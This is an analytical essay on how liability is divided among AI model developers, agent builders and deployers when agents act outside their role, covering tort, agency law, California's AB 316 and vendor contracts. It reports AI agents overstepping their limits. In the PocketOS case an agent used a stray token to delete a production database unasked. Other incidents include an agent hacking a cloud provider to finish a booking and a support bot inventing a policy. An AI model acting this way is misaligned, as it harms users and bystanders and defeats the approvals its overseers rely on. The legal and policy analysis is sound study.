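# Dividing responsibility between model developers and deployers when an AI agent acts outside its role

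## What out-of-scope behavior is and which companies are involved

The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* defines AI agents as programs in which an AI model plans and carries out a task with tools, beyond answering a single prompt. Most agent products combine the work of several companies. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) reports that these products largely use models from outside suppliers or adapt open-source ones. Out-of-scope behavior, or role-boundary failure, is an action or advice that goes beyond the tasks, data and actions someone has authorized for the agent. When it injures someone, the law has to determine which company owes that person compensation, and the companies have to work out how to share the cost.

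In most jurisdictions, AI agents cannot owe duties or be sued, because only people, companies and other legally recognized entities can (*Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, Solicitors Journal). California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, also bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). This still leaves open which company is responsible. *Acting with AI* (2026) treats the division of responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design as unresolved by California's new AI statutes, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds the remaining gaps widest for model developers.

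### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere and running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in "staging", a test copy of the software, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, which works as a key to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, which deleted a storage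 volume in nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and its backups.

On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway then recovered the missing data, apparently in full. The lasting damage is probably a few days of disruption and emergency work, much less than Crane feared when he wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

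When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, since models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out. The rules quoted in the reply are more useful. Crane says they match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. One tells the agent never to guess, which it did not follow. Another forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover what the agent did, although its purpose did.

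Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the model's share of the blame for a later article. He complained that Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails able to stop commands that could destroy a production environment. He also complained that Railway let one command erase a volume without confirmation, stored backups inside the volume they were supposed to protect, and made every token "effectively root", with full control.

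Railway conceded much of this. In its response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab acknowledged that a deletion sent through the API took effect at once, while the same deletion on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended the delay to the API. The two accounts conflict on tokens. Abdelwahab says that Crane's token had account-wide access and lists narrower kinds that work only in one workspace, project or environment, though he grants that Railway's process for creating tokens steered users toward the broad kind. But as he describes them, the narrower tokens limit only where a key works, not what it can do there. Crane thought he had a key that could change domains but not delete data. A token for the production project, if that is where the domains were, would probably still have allowed the deletion.

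Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anysphere or Anthropic, and Live Science was still waiting for Anthropic's reply when it published.

| Company | Part in the incident | What it controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Trained the model | How readily the model takes drastic steps; what it tested and disclosed; its rules for customers |
| Anysphere | Built the agent product | Cursor's standing instructions and tools; when the agent had to stop for approval |
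| Railway | Hosted the data | What a token could do; whether a deletion needed confirmation; how long it stayed reversible |
| PocketOS | Connected the agent and used it | Project rules; where the token lay; whether a recent backup existed elsewhere |

Anthropic's row is the hardest to assess because its system card for Opus 4.6, the report a developer publishes on a model's testing, contains both favorable and unfavorable results. In coding tests, Anthropic found the model more consistently cautious than its predecessor about risky infrastructure actions, such as wiping data volumes. In other tests, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface on tasks that Anthropic had made impossible. It often worked around the obstacle without asking, and unlike earlier models, it did so even when its instructions discouraged this. According to a separate Anthropic risk report, covered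 in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the model also at times took risky actions without requesting permission when coding. Anthropic therefore knew of the general tendency and had told its customers about it. That disclosure could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on the theory of liability.

### The roles, and companies that hold several

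Four roles recur in these disputes. The *model developer*, also called the model provider, trains the base model and supplies it to others. The *application builder* turns a model into an agent product by adding instructions, tools and permissions. The *integrator* connects that product to a particular organization's systems and data, and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. PocketOS, a small company, was both integrator and deployer, which is common when a firm sets up its own tools.

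People often use the word "developer" for more than one of these roles. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists both Anthropic and Anysphere as "developers" in the PocketOS case, although Anthropic trained the model and Anysphere built a product on it. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that the word is too imprecise for analyzing liability, because a model maker, an application company, a systems integrator and a business customer can all do development work and each control a different part of what happened. The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently, and the "provider" of an agent under the Act is often the application builder.

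A company's role can also change from one incident to the next. In April 2025 Anysphere ran an AI support bot for Cursor's users, and the AI Incident Database lists it as both developer and deployer in that incident. Anthropic is both model developer and application builder for its coding agent, Claude Code, which allegedly deleted 48,000 of a user's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. Railway also offers an agent. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo complained that "the integrated AI agent", apparently Railway's, had deleted a database after a request to analyze a connection error. If the agent was Railway's, the company was the application builder in that case as well as the host.

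A cloud host that only receives an agent's commands supplies a tool the agent uses, which fits none of the four roles. It may still have encouraged the agent's use. Railway, for example, advertises a one-command set-up for Cursor, Claude Code and similar products. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) includes such companies by dividing an agent into the language model, the "wrapper" software that coordinates it, the tools and the user. Burgess's rule is that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. The model need not respond to a prompt, the wrapper need not act on the model's reply, and the tool's configuration determines whether a request goes through. In the PocketOS case, this rule makes Anysphere responsible for turning the model's output into a live command and Railway responsible for executing it, while PocketOS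 has final responsibility as the agent's owner. Burgess is describing causation, not the law of any country. His premise that every recipient is free to refuse also fits Cursor's software much better than it fits Crane, who had nine seconds and was not asked for approval.

### Where scope is set

The limits on what an agent may do come from several sources. The model developer sets the outer limits through training, which shapes what the model tends to do, and through a usage policy, which sets out what customers may use it for. The application builder writes standing instructions, usually in a *system prompt*, a text the model receives before any request. The integrator grants technical permissions: accounts, tokens, and access to files. The user's request then narrows the scope further, mostly by implication. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder has not listed the files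 it must keep.

Software enforces permissions whatever the model produces, while instructions and requests are text that a model usually follows but sometimes does not. Crane drew the same lesson, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Brinsa makes a similar distinction and says that the PocketOS agent broke its rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. That is true in the sense that Railway's system allowed the deletion. But nobody gave the agent the token it used. The agent found a token meant for managing domains and used it to delete data, and a court could reasonably see that as exceeding its authority even though the token worked.

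The effect of each layer can be partly measured. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent products with six base models on harmless requests, in 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. The paper calls an action overeager if the prompt doesn't explicitly or implicitly authorize it and it either changes something on the system or reads from a fixed list of sensitive places. In one scenario, a user asks for a cleanup of a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials.

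The user's wording had a large effect. On one set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out the limits of the user's consent, but it overstepped 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed only that passage. The builder's product design had an even larger effect. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped at rates between 0.2% and 4.5% depending on the model, while the three more permissive products ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.1% in one product to 27.7% in another. Changing the model within one product also moved the rate by as much as 15.9 percentage points.

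These figures make it hard to blame any one layer by default, but they are not accident rates. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios that separate cautious behavior from reckless behavior, and they ran the agents with the permission gate disabled. The same caution applies to *SNARE* (2026), which used scenarios built to provoke overeager behavior and found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs. The boundary of out-of-scope behavior is also somewhat uncertain. When Qu and colleagues had 50 samples labeled again, agreement was good but incomplete, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and companies disputing liability would presumably agree less.

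### Five kinds of failure

The phrase "out of scope" covers at least five different events, and they tend to point at different companies.

PocketOS is an example of an agent using a permission for something other than its purpose. There was no attacker, and the user's request was innocent. The problem has persisted since Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the later model Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production system for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Making agents more capable may not solve this, since an agent can do its job well and still cause damage along the way. The obvious candidates for responsibility are whoever trained the model, whoever decided when it must ask for approval, and whoever left the access in place.

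An agent can also advise outside its subject, as when a furniture shop's service agent tells a customer how to treat a burn. Technical permissions don't prevent this, because giving advice requires no access to anything, and the advice does harm only if the customer relies on it. Anysphere's support bot is a borderline case, because login questions were within its subject but making company policy was not. When users asked why they had been logged out of Cursor, the bot reportedly cited a login policy that Anysphere had never adopted, after which some of them canceled their subscriptions.

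Sometimes the user pushes the agent out of its role with a *jailbreak*, which is wording designed to make the model drop its restrictions. Doing so weakens the user's own legal claim if the user is harmed, and anyone else who is harmed can sue the user as well as the companies.

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts hostile text in an email, web page or file that the agent reads while working, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The user has done nothing wrong and the attacker is often impossible to find, so in practice the companies are left to argue over who should have kept untrusted text away from powerful tools.

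Finally, the deployer may use the agent for something the model developer forbade. The agent might then follow its instructions exactly and be out of scope only under the developer's rules. *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (Waqas, 2026) describes a possible example, in which a Railway engineer admitted running AI agents against a rival, Primcloud. Primcloud's founder says the agents looked for customer secrets and scanned its network. No data was lost. Whether this case belongs here depends on the usage policy of the model behind the agents and on whether the engineer was acting for Railway or alone.

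Model developers already measure some of these tendencies separately. Anthropic's system card gives Opus 4.6 separate scores for cooperating with misuse by users, complying with harmful instructions in the system prompt, and ignoring explicit limits. Real incidents are harder to classify because the companies involved have reasons to describe them differently. According to Brinsa, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. That does not describe PocketOS, where nobody requested a deletion, but it is a good reason to check the logs before accepting a company's claim that its agent went "rogue".

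### Who pays the injured person, and who pays in the end

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Position*, a paper that connects machine-learning research to tort law, says negligence involving AI agents depends on who can best prevent the harm and what care is reasonable to expect. More than one company can be negligent over the same event. Crane may have been careless to keep a working token in a stray file, and Railway may have been careless to let one command permanently erase a volume. Reasonable care also includes warnings and purchasing decisions. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts claims that vendors failed to warn deployers about agents entering third-party systems on their own. It also predicts that courts will ask whether a business chose its AI vendor with reasonable care. However, many common-law courts restrict negligence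 claims for purely financial loss, which is most of what the rental businesses suffered.

Under *strict liability*, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but typically must still prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A manufacturer can therefore be liable even if it did everything a careful company would do.

*Joint and several liability* matters when several companies are liable for the same loss. Suppose a rental business proves a loss of $90,000 against three companies, and a court sets their shares at $45,000, $30,000 and $15,000. Under this rule, the business may collect the whole $90,000 from any of them, but no more than $90,000 in total. Without the rule, it must collect each share separately, and if the company that owes $15,000 is bankrupt, the business loses that money.

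*Contribution*, which EU law calls recourse, is a company's claim against the others after it has paid more than its share. If the company with the $45,000 share paid everything, it can seek $30,000 and $15,000 from the other two. If one of them is insolvent, its unpaid share now falls on the companies that can pay, not on the rental business.

An *indemnity* is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, so the final split of the cost can differ considerably from the shares a court assigns. A *liability cap* limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other. Both generally bind only the companies that signed. If Anysphere had promised to indemnify PocketOS, PocketOS could ask Anysphere to cover a rental business's claim, but PocketOS would still owe the rental business even if Anysphere never paid.

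## The view that the deployer should answer first

A person harmed by an agent usually knows only one of the companies behind it. An airline passenger, for example, deals with the airline, has no contract with whoever built its chatbot, and may be unable to find out whose model the chatbot runs on. The deployer-first view therefore has the injured person claim against the deployer, which then pursues its suppliers if it thinks they were at fault.

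Besides convenience, there are good reasons for the deployer to answer first. It chose to give the task to an agent, it granted the access that made the damage possible, and it keeps the savings when the agent works. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says a deployer typically controls which of its data the agent can reach, whether the agent can read, write or delete, what extra instructions it receives, and how people oversee it. The model developer sees little of this. The paper also counts using an agent for the wrong job as the deployer's error, and a model developer can do little about a customer that gives a drafting tool the power to send payments.

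Schneier (2026) also argues in *AI and Liability* that a company is liable for inaccuracies in summaries written by people it hires, and is bound by contracts its human representatives sign in its name. If it could avoid these obligations by using software, it would have a reason to replace its staff even where the software did the work worse. This is probably the best argument for the view, because it needs no theory of what an AI agent is. However, it shows only that a deployer should be no better off than an employer, and leaves open whether the deployer's suppliers should pay as well.

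A company may not know that it is a deployer if an employee started using an agent without asking. Blycha, Myint and colleagues, who are promoting a legal registry for agents, argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that unapproved use is now so widespread that directors ought to know of the risk even when they do not know of the particular agent.

### Agency law and vicarious liability

Agency law determines when a representative's acts bind the person represented. Schneier writes that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them as such. Treating them that way is a reasonable proposal, but saying they already are agents overstates the current law. Because software is not a legal person, courts would have to apply agency law by analogy, and the analogy is weakest when an AI agent acts outside its role.

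*Actual authority* covers what the principal has told the agent to do, expressly or by implication, as the agent reasonably understands it. Out-of-scope behavior falls outside it by definition. Nobody at PocketOS authorized a deletion, so a court that looked only at actual authority would not hold the deployer responsible in the cases that cause disputes.

*Apparent authority* is more useful. It binds a principal whose own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. A company that puts a bot on its support page leads customers to think the bot can speak about support, so the rule would probably have covered Cursor's support bot when it invented a login policy. The rule helps less when a customer takes burn advice from a furniture shop's agent, since nothing the shop did suggested that the agent was there to give medical advice. It doesn't help people who never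 dealt with the agent, such as the car rental businesses that lost their bookings.

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. Breaking the employer's rules does not by itself take the employee outside the job. Courts have traditionally distinguished a detour, such as a delivery driver going two streets out of the way for lunch, from a "frolic", such as taking the van to visit a friend in another town. If the driver hits someone, the employer is usually liable during a detour but not during a frolic.

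The rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs is hard to apply to an AI agent for two reasons. The employer's liability depends on a wrong by the employee, and software that owes no legal duties cannot commit one. Courts also identify a frolic, in which an employee leaves work for personal reasons, partly by asking whose purposes the employee was serving, and an AI agent has no personal errands to run.

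A hypothetical from the Singapore working group illustrates the second difficulty. Alice tells her personal-assistant agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. Her details are in a document on a cloud service that is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the cloud company's servers to get them. The hack causes more downtime and exposes other people's data, and some of those people become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent acknowledges that the action is high-impact but adds that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up.

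The paper treats Alice as an ordinary user. If a company had been in her place, its liability would depend on the test used to decide whether the agent had left its job. Under a purpose test, the agent never left, because everything it did was meant to get the booking. That test would make deployers liable for almost anything an agent does, which is close to strict liability. Under a test of how far the agent strayed from its task, it left the job entirely, so deployers would be excused in the worst cases. When a human employee goes on a frolic, the injured person can at least sue the employee, but here there is no employee to sue.

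The working group considered agency law only briefly and gave priority to contract and negligence. When an agent does as instructed, IMDA accepts the simpler idea that courts can "look through" it to whoever gave the instruction. IMDA finds it much harder to assign responsibility when an agent deviates from its instructions, because no human intended the particular act.

Singapore's courts faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after a technical glitch led a trading algorithm to sell one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which ran the exchange, argued that the trades should be reversed because the other side had known they were a mistake. The majority asked what the algorithm's programmer knew when writing it, found no knowledge of the mistake, and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable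 trader would have seen an obvious error. The majority's test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but less well for an agent that may do something its builder and its user never contemplated. IMDA treats the test's application to such agents as an open question.

### Moffatt and two neighboring cases

The best-known ruling against a deployer avoided these problems by not using agency law. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that a traveler could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The chatbot also linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt booked flights in both directions for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within days. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives later admitted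 that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal found that the airline owed the duty because of its commercial relationship with Moffatt, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

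Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and called the argument remarkable. That phrase is Rivers's paraphrase of an argument the airline never explained, though Schneier and others quote it as the airline's own defense. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. He did not ask whether the chatbot was an agent or what authority it had.

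That reasoning is simple and probably right for false statements to customers. It helps much less when an agent acts in someone else's system or harms a stranger to whom the deployer may owe no duty of care. The working group in Singapore was unsure whether the companies behind Alice's agent owed one to the cloud company or its users, because recognizing it might create a duty to the world at large.

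The ruling also carries little legal weight. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. Its small-claims decisions settle the parties' dispute but do not bind later judges. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling a milestone and an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for private-law scholars, calls it a "low-level decision" and its analysis superficial.

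The case was also thinly argued. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline relied on its contract terms without filing them, so a better-prepared company might have done better. It did not say what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place about three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the leading case on AI agents may have involved a scripted bot. No supplier took part, so Rivers did not have to consider how an airline and its vendor should share the loss.

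A German court reached a similar result against a much larger company in June 2026. According to Schneier, it held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above search results. The court rejected the defense that users can check for themselves, and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google both made the system and ran it, so the court did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer. Its business-activity reasoning would also apply to a company that publishes summaries from another developer's model, but it doesn't settle whether that developer would be liable too. The ruling may not be final, since Schneier discusses what would follow "if the German ruling holds".

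*Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, concerns the vendor's liability. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a rejected applicant's discrimination claim against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent, as Blycha and colleagues note. "Agent" here means the vendor, which can be sued, and not its software. The theory is available because US job-discrimination statutes cover employers' agents as well as employers, and it might not be available elsewhere. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated.

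*Mobley* is an awkward precedent for the deployer-first view. It leaves employers exposed to liability, but it also lets the injured person sue the vendor directly. Deployers would like the reasoning, which is that the more of a decision a deployer hands over to a vendor's system, the more the vendor appears to be doing the deployer's job.

### AB 316 and the regulators

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from blaming its autonomy. This covers model developers and deployers, and usually application builders and integrators. A cloud host that only received an agent's command may fall outside the wording, but it would still have to answer for its own safeguards.

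The statute removes one defense and creates no new liability. Suppose an agent at a Californian clinic emails a patient's records to a stranger. The clinic cannot argue that the software acted on its own. It can still argue that something else caused the leak, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that another company was at fault, for example because the application builder had removed an approval step. The statute still allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", which apparently means that no share of the blame can be assigned to the AI itself.

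In practice the change may be small. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for senators, found no case in which the autonomy defense had succeeded and gave only one example of an attempt, the foreign case *Moffatt*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The industry groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. An amendment in September 2025 clarified which defenses and evidence remain available.

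The foreseeability defense could revive some of the old argument, since "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this" is close to "the agent did it on its own". But courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and care less about exactly how it happened. Blycha and colleagues argue that deployers should already know such harm is possible, because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions.

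FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson summed up the deployer-first view at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, an opinion piece from the following week, takes this to mean that a company is responsible for its own agents. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, reports that Reuters understood Ferguson to mean the developers who instruct agents, but thinks his logic makes whoever gave the instruction responsible, often the deployer's own staff.

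All of them extend an analogy that covers only a tool that does what someone told it to do, which leaves out cases like PocketOS. Ferguson's earlier record does suggest some sympathy for suppliers. Brinsa recalls that in 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson thought a provider should answer for a customer's misuse only if it knew or had reason to know of the customer's unlawful purpose. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

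Ferguson's remarks are not law, and the rest of the US government has not agreed that the deployer should answer first. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into how the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the evaluation group METR control agents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, finds it unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be to blame.

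The same report quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them and that "no one could be liable under current law". The main US hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent, so a deployer that never intended a break-in may not be liable under it, even if an ordinary negligence claim against the deployer would succeed.

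Singapore published two documents on AI agents in 2026. The first, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, is voluntary guidance. It advises organizations to limit what their agents can access and to define when a person must approve an action. A court might treat this advice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but the framework does not assign liability.

The second, the May discussion paper, addresses that question but does not choose the deployer. Its working group had more than 20 members, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta who did not speak for their employers. Most members thought contract and negligence law could handle many cases. Some wanted to demand more of companies closer to the final use, which favors the deployer-first view. Others replied that developers have the most control over their models and should build in strong protections from the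 start.

### Deployers that cannot change the model or cannot pay

The main objection to making the deployer answer first is that it may have been unable to prevent the failure. A deployer cannot retrain a commercial model or inspect how it was trained. According to IMDA, companies nearer the final use know more about its risks but can do less about the agent's basic behavior. In tests by Qu and colleagues, the choice of model affected how often agents overstepped, but a customer choosing between products would have had no easy way to learn this.

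Employers cannot inspect or retrain an employee's mind, but the law still holds them liable because they choose the employee, supervise the work and profit from it. A deployer can similarly test an agent before relying on it, withhold dangerous permissions, require approval for drastic steps, or decide that a task is unsuitable for it, all without access to the model's internals. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach without knowing how Anthropic trained Opus 4.6.

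Deployers differ from employers in two ways. A supplier can replace the model behind a product without the deployer's choosing the change, whereas outsiders rarely replace an employer's staff. Agents are also harder to supervise because they act so quickly, as the nine-second deletion showed. These differences are stronger reasons to let the deployer recover money from its suppliers than to let it refuse to compensate the injured person, who had even less control than the deployer.

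The deployer may be unable to pay, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a customer proves a loss of $90,000 against a small deployer that has $20,000 and no insurance. If the customer can sue only the deployer, $70,000 goes unpaid, however large the model developer's share of the fault. The smallest deployers are also the least able to negotiate. The Singapore group worried that stronger companies would use their terms to pass the risk down the chain to whoever could not refuse it.

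Defenders of the view can answer that a deployer that pays first need not bear the final cost. The group discussed naming one company to compensate the injured person and then recover the money from the others, and suggested choosing it by "financial capability or proximity". In the Air Canada case, the same company meets both criteria, but in the PocketOS case, the company closest to the rental businesses was probably the least able to pay them. Requiring deployers to carry insurance could cover the shortfall, but the paper leaves insurance for later study.

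Suing the deployer first makes sense if it is solvent or insured, but a deployer that is neither is a poor choice as the only defendant. Even a deployer that can pay then faces a second dispute, with the companies that built the product. It has to show what went wrong inside a product it did not build, and its contracts may limit what it can recover from those companies.

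## The view that the companies should settle it by contract

On the contractual view, the law decides whom an injured person can sue, and the companies agree by contract, before anything goes wrong, how to divide the loss. A deployer that has compensated an injured person will usually turn next to its contracts.

One argument for settling responsibility by contract is that the companies that build products on a model can judge how much damage those products could do better than the model's developer can. A developer may sell the same model to a company that suggests recipes and to a company that moves customers' money, and it often cannot tell how harmful a failure in either product would be. Suppose the payments company estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that its agent causes a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, which the company can add to its prices, insure against,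 or reduce by making the agent ask before it sends money. If the developer had to cover this risk for all its customers, it would probably raise prices for all of them. The recipe company would then be paying for the payments company's accidents, and the payments company would have less reason to add the approval step.

A contract can also divide a loss when nobody can establish its cause. HHQ, a Malaysian law firm, advises companies to allocate responsibility for agents in advance because an agent can act differently each time it gets the same instruction, and it is often hard to tell afterwards which component was at fault. A court normally has to find a cause before it can apportion blame, but a contract can require payment whenever a specified event occurs, such as a refund above an agreed limit.

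Both arguments assume that the companies have bargained over the risk that an agent will misbehave. The model developers' standard terms suggest that many customers have instead accepted contracts written mainly for a different risk.

### What the model developers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the company to defend a paying customer, and pay any resulting judgment, when a third party claims that the customer's permitted use of the service or its outputs infringes intellectual property (IP). OpenAI makes a similar promise in its Services Agreement, and its *Service terms* (2026) extend that promise to output generated for API and enterprise customers. Google Cloud offers separate indemnities for training data and generated output, and describes both as protection against IP claims. None of these promises covers a deleted database, a mistaken payment or harmful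 advice.

The promises took this form in 2023. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Adobe, IBM, OpenAI and Google among the companies offering IP protection by the end of that year, all with exceptions and generally not for free users. Since then, the promises have changed less than the product names. Google Cloud (2026) included its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in an April list of "indemnified services", and a hurried buyer could take this to mean that Google covers what the agents do.

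Customers promise more in return. Anthropic's customers must cover it against outsiders' claims related to their inputs, or to any use that breaks its usage policy. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement goes further, making the customer cover any outsider's claim related to a "Customer Application", whether or not the customer broke a rule. An agent that a company builds on OpenAI's models is such an application, so the clause covers claims about nearly everything the agent might do to an outsider. Google widened its version in October 2026 to include breaches involving AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a largely machine-written summary from a service that archives companies' terms.

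The liability caps look more even but still protect the developer better. Anthropic and OpenAI each limit both sides' liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and ConductAtlas quotes a limit on Google's liability that also depends on 12 months' fees. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* indicates that OpenAI kept its cap and its IP indemnity in the version dated January 1, 2026. But indemnities under Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms fall outside the cap, and ConductAtlas reports the same of the Google customer's indemnity. The customer's uncapped indemnity covers much more than the developer's, which is limited to IP.

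| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer covers the customer for | IP claims over permitted, paid use and its outputs | IP claims over the services and their outputs | IP claims over the services, training data and generated output |
| Main exclusions | Customer's inputs, modifications, combinations with other technology, breach of the terms | Customer's content, modifications and applications; safety features ignored; beta services | Trademark claims; use after an infringement notice; unpaid use |
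| Customer covers the developer for | Inputs and other customer data; use that breaks the usage policy | Its applications and content; use that breaks the agreement | Its data and applications; breaches of the acceptable use policy, including those involving AI agents |
| Cap | 12 months' fees, indemnities excepted | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, gross negligence and willful misconduct | 12 months' fees, customer's indemnity excepted |
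| Rules on agents and human review | Customer must keep agents' actions within the policy; a qualified person reviews high-risk recommendations | Customer answers for agents' actions; a human reviews high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | No AI agents in high-risk activities |

The exclusions weaken even the IP indemnity for companies that build agents. An agent product nearly always combines the model with other companies' software, and both Anthropic and OpenAI exclude claims to the extent that they arise from such a combination. Google wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* withdraws the output indemnity if the customer lacked the rights to data it used to customize a model.

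OpenAI has also written a clause specifically for "dots", its name for one of its agent features. ConductAtlas dates the clause to September 30, 2026. Under it, the user decides what access, authority and instructions a dot receives, must supervise it in proportion to the stakes, and is responsible for the actions it takes "on your behalf". The user is probably responsible even for actions nobody asked for, because the clause also makes the user responsible for setting limits and reviewing actions, though a user could argue that such actions were not taken on their behalf. The clause allocates responsibility between OpenAI and the user, but does not by itself require the user to reimburse OpenAI.

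### How an agent's mistake can become its customer's breach

Breaking a usage policy can change who pays. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review certain high-risk recommendations, including those about medical treatment, credit, hiring and housing, before they reach an individual or decide that individual's case. It also requires telling the individual that AI was involved. If the model controls dangerous machinery, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and count transactions and submissions as actions. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* has a similar rule for people who use ChatGPT's own agent.

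Anthropic also makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy follow these rules, including when they act through tools and connected systems, though the rules read as if they were written for customers who decide to cut corners. In the Singapore working group's hypothetical, an agent hacked a cloud company to find Alice's details. The policy forbids unauthorized access, and Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives attempted "privilege escalation or system exploitation" as an example. If a company had built that agent on Anthropic's model, Anthropic could argue that the hack broke the policy and that the builder must therefore cover the cloud company's claim.

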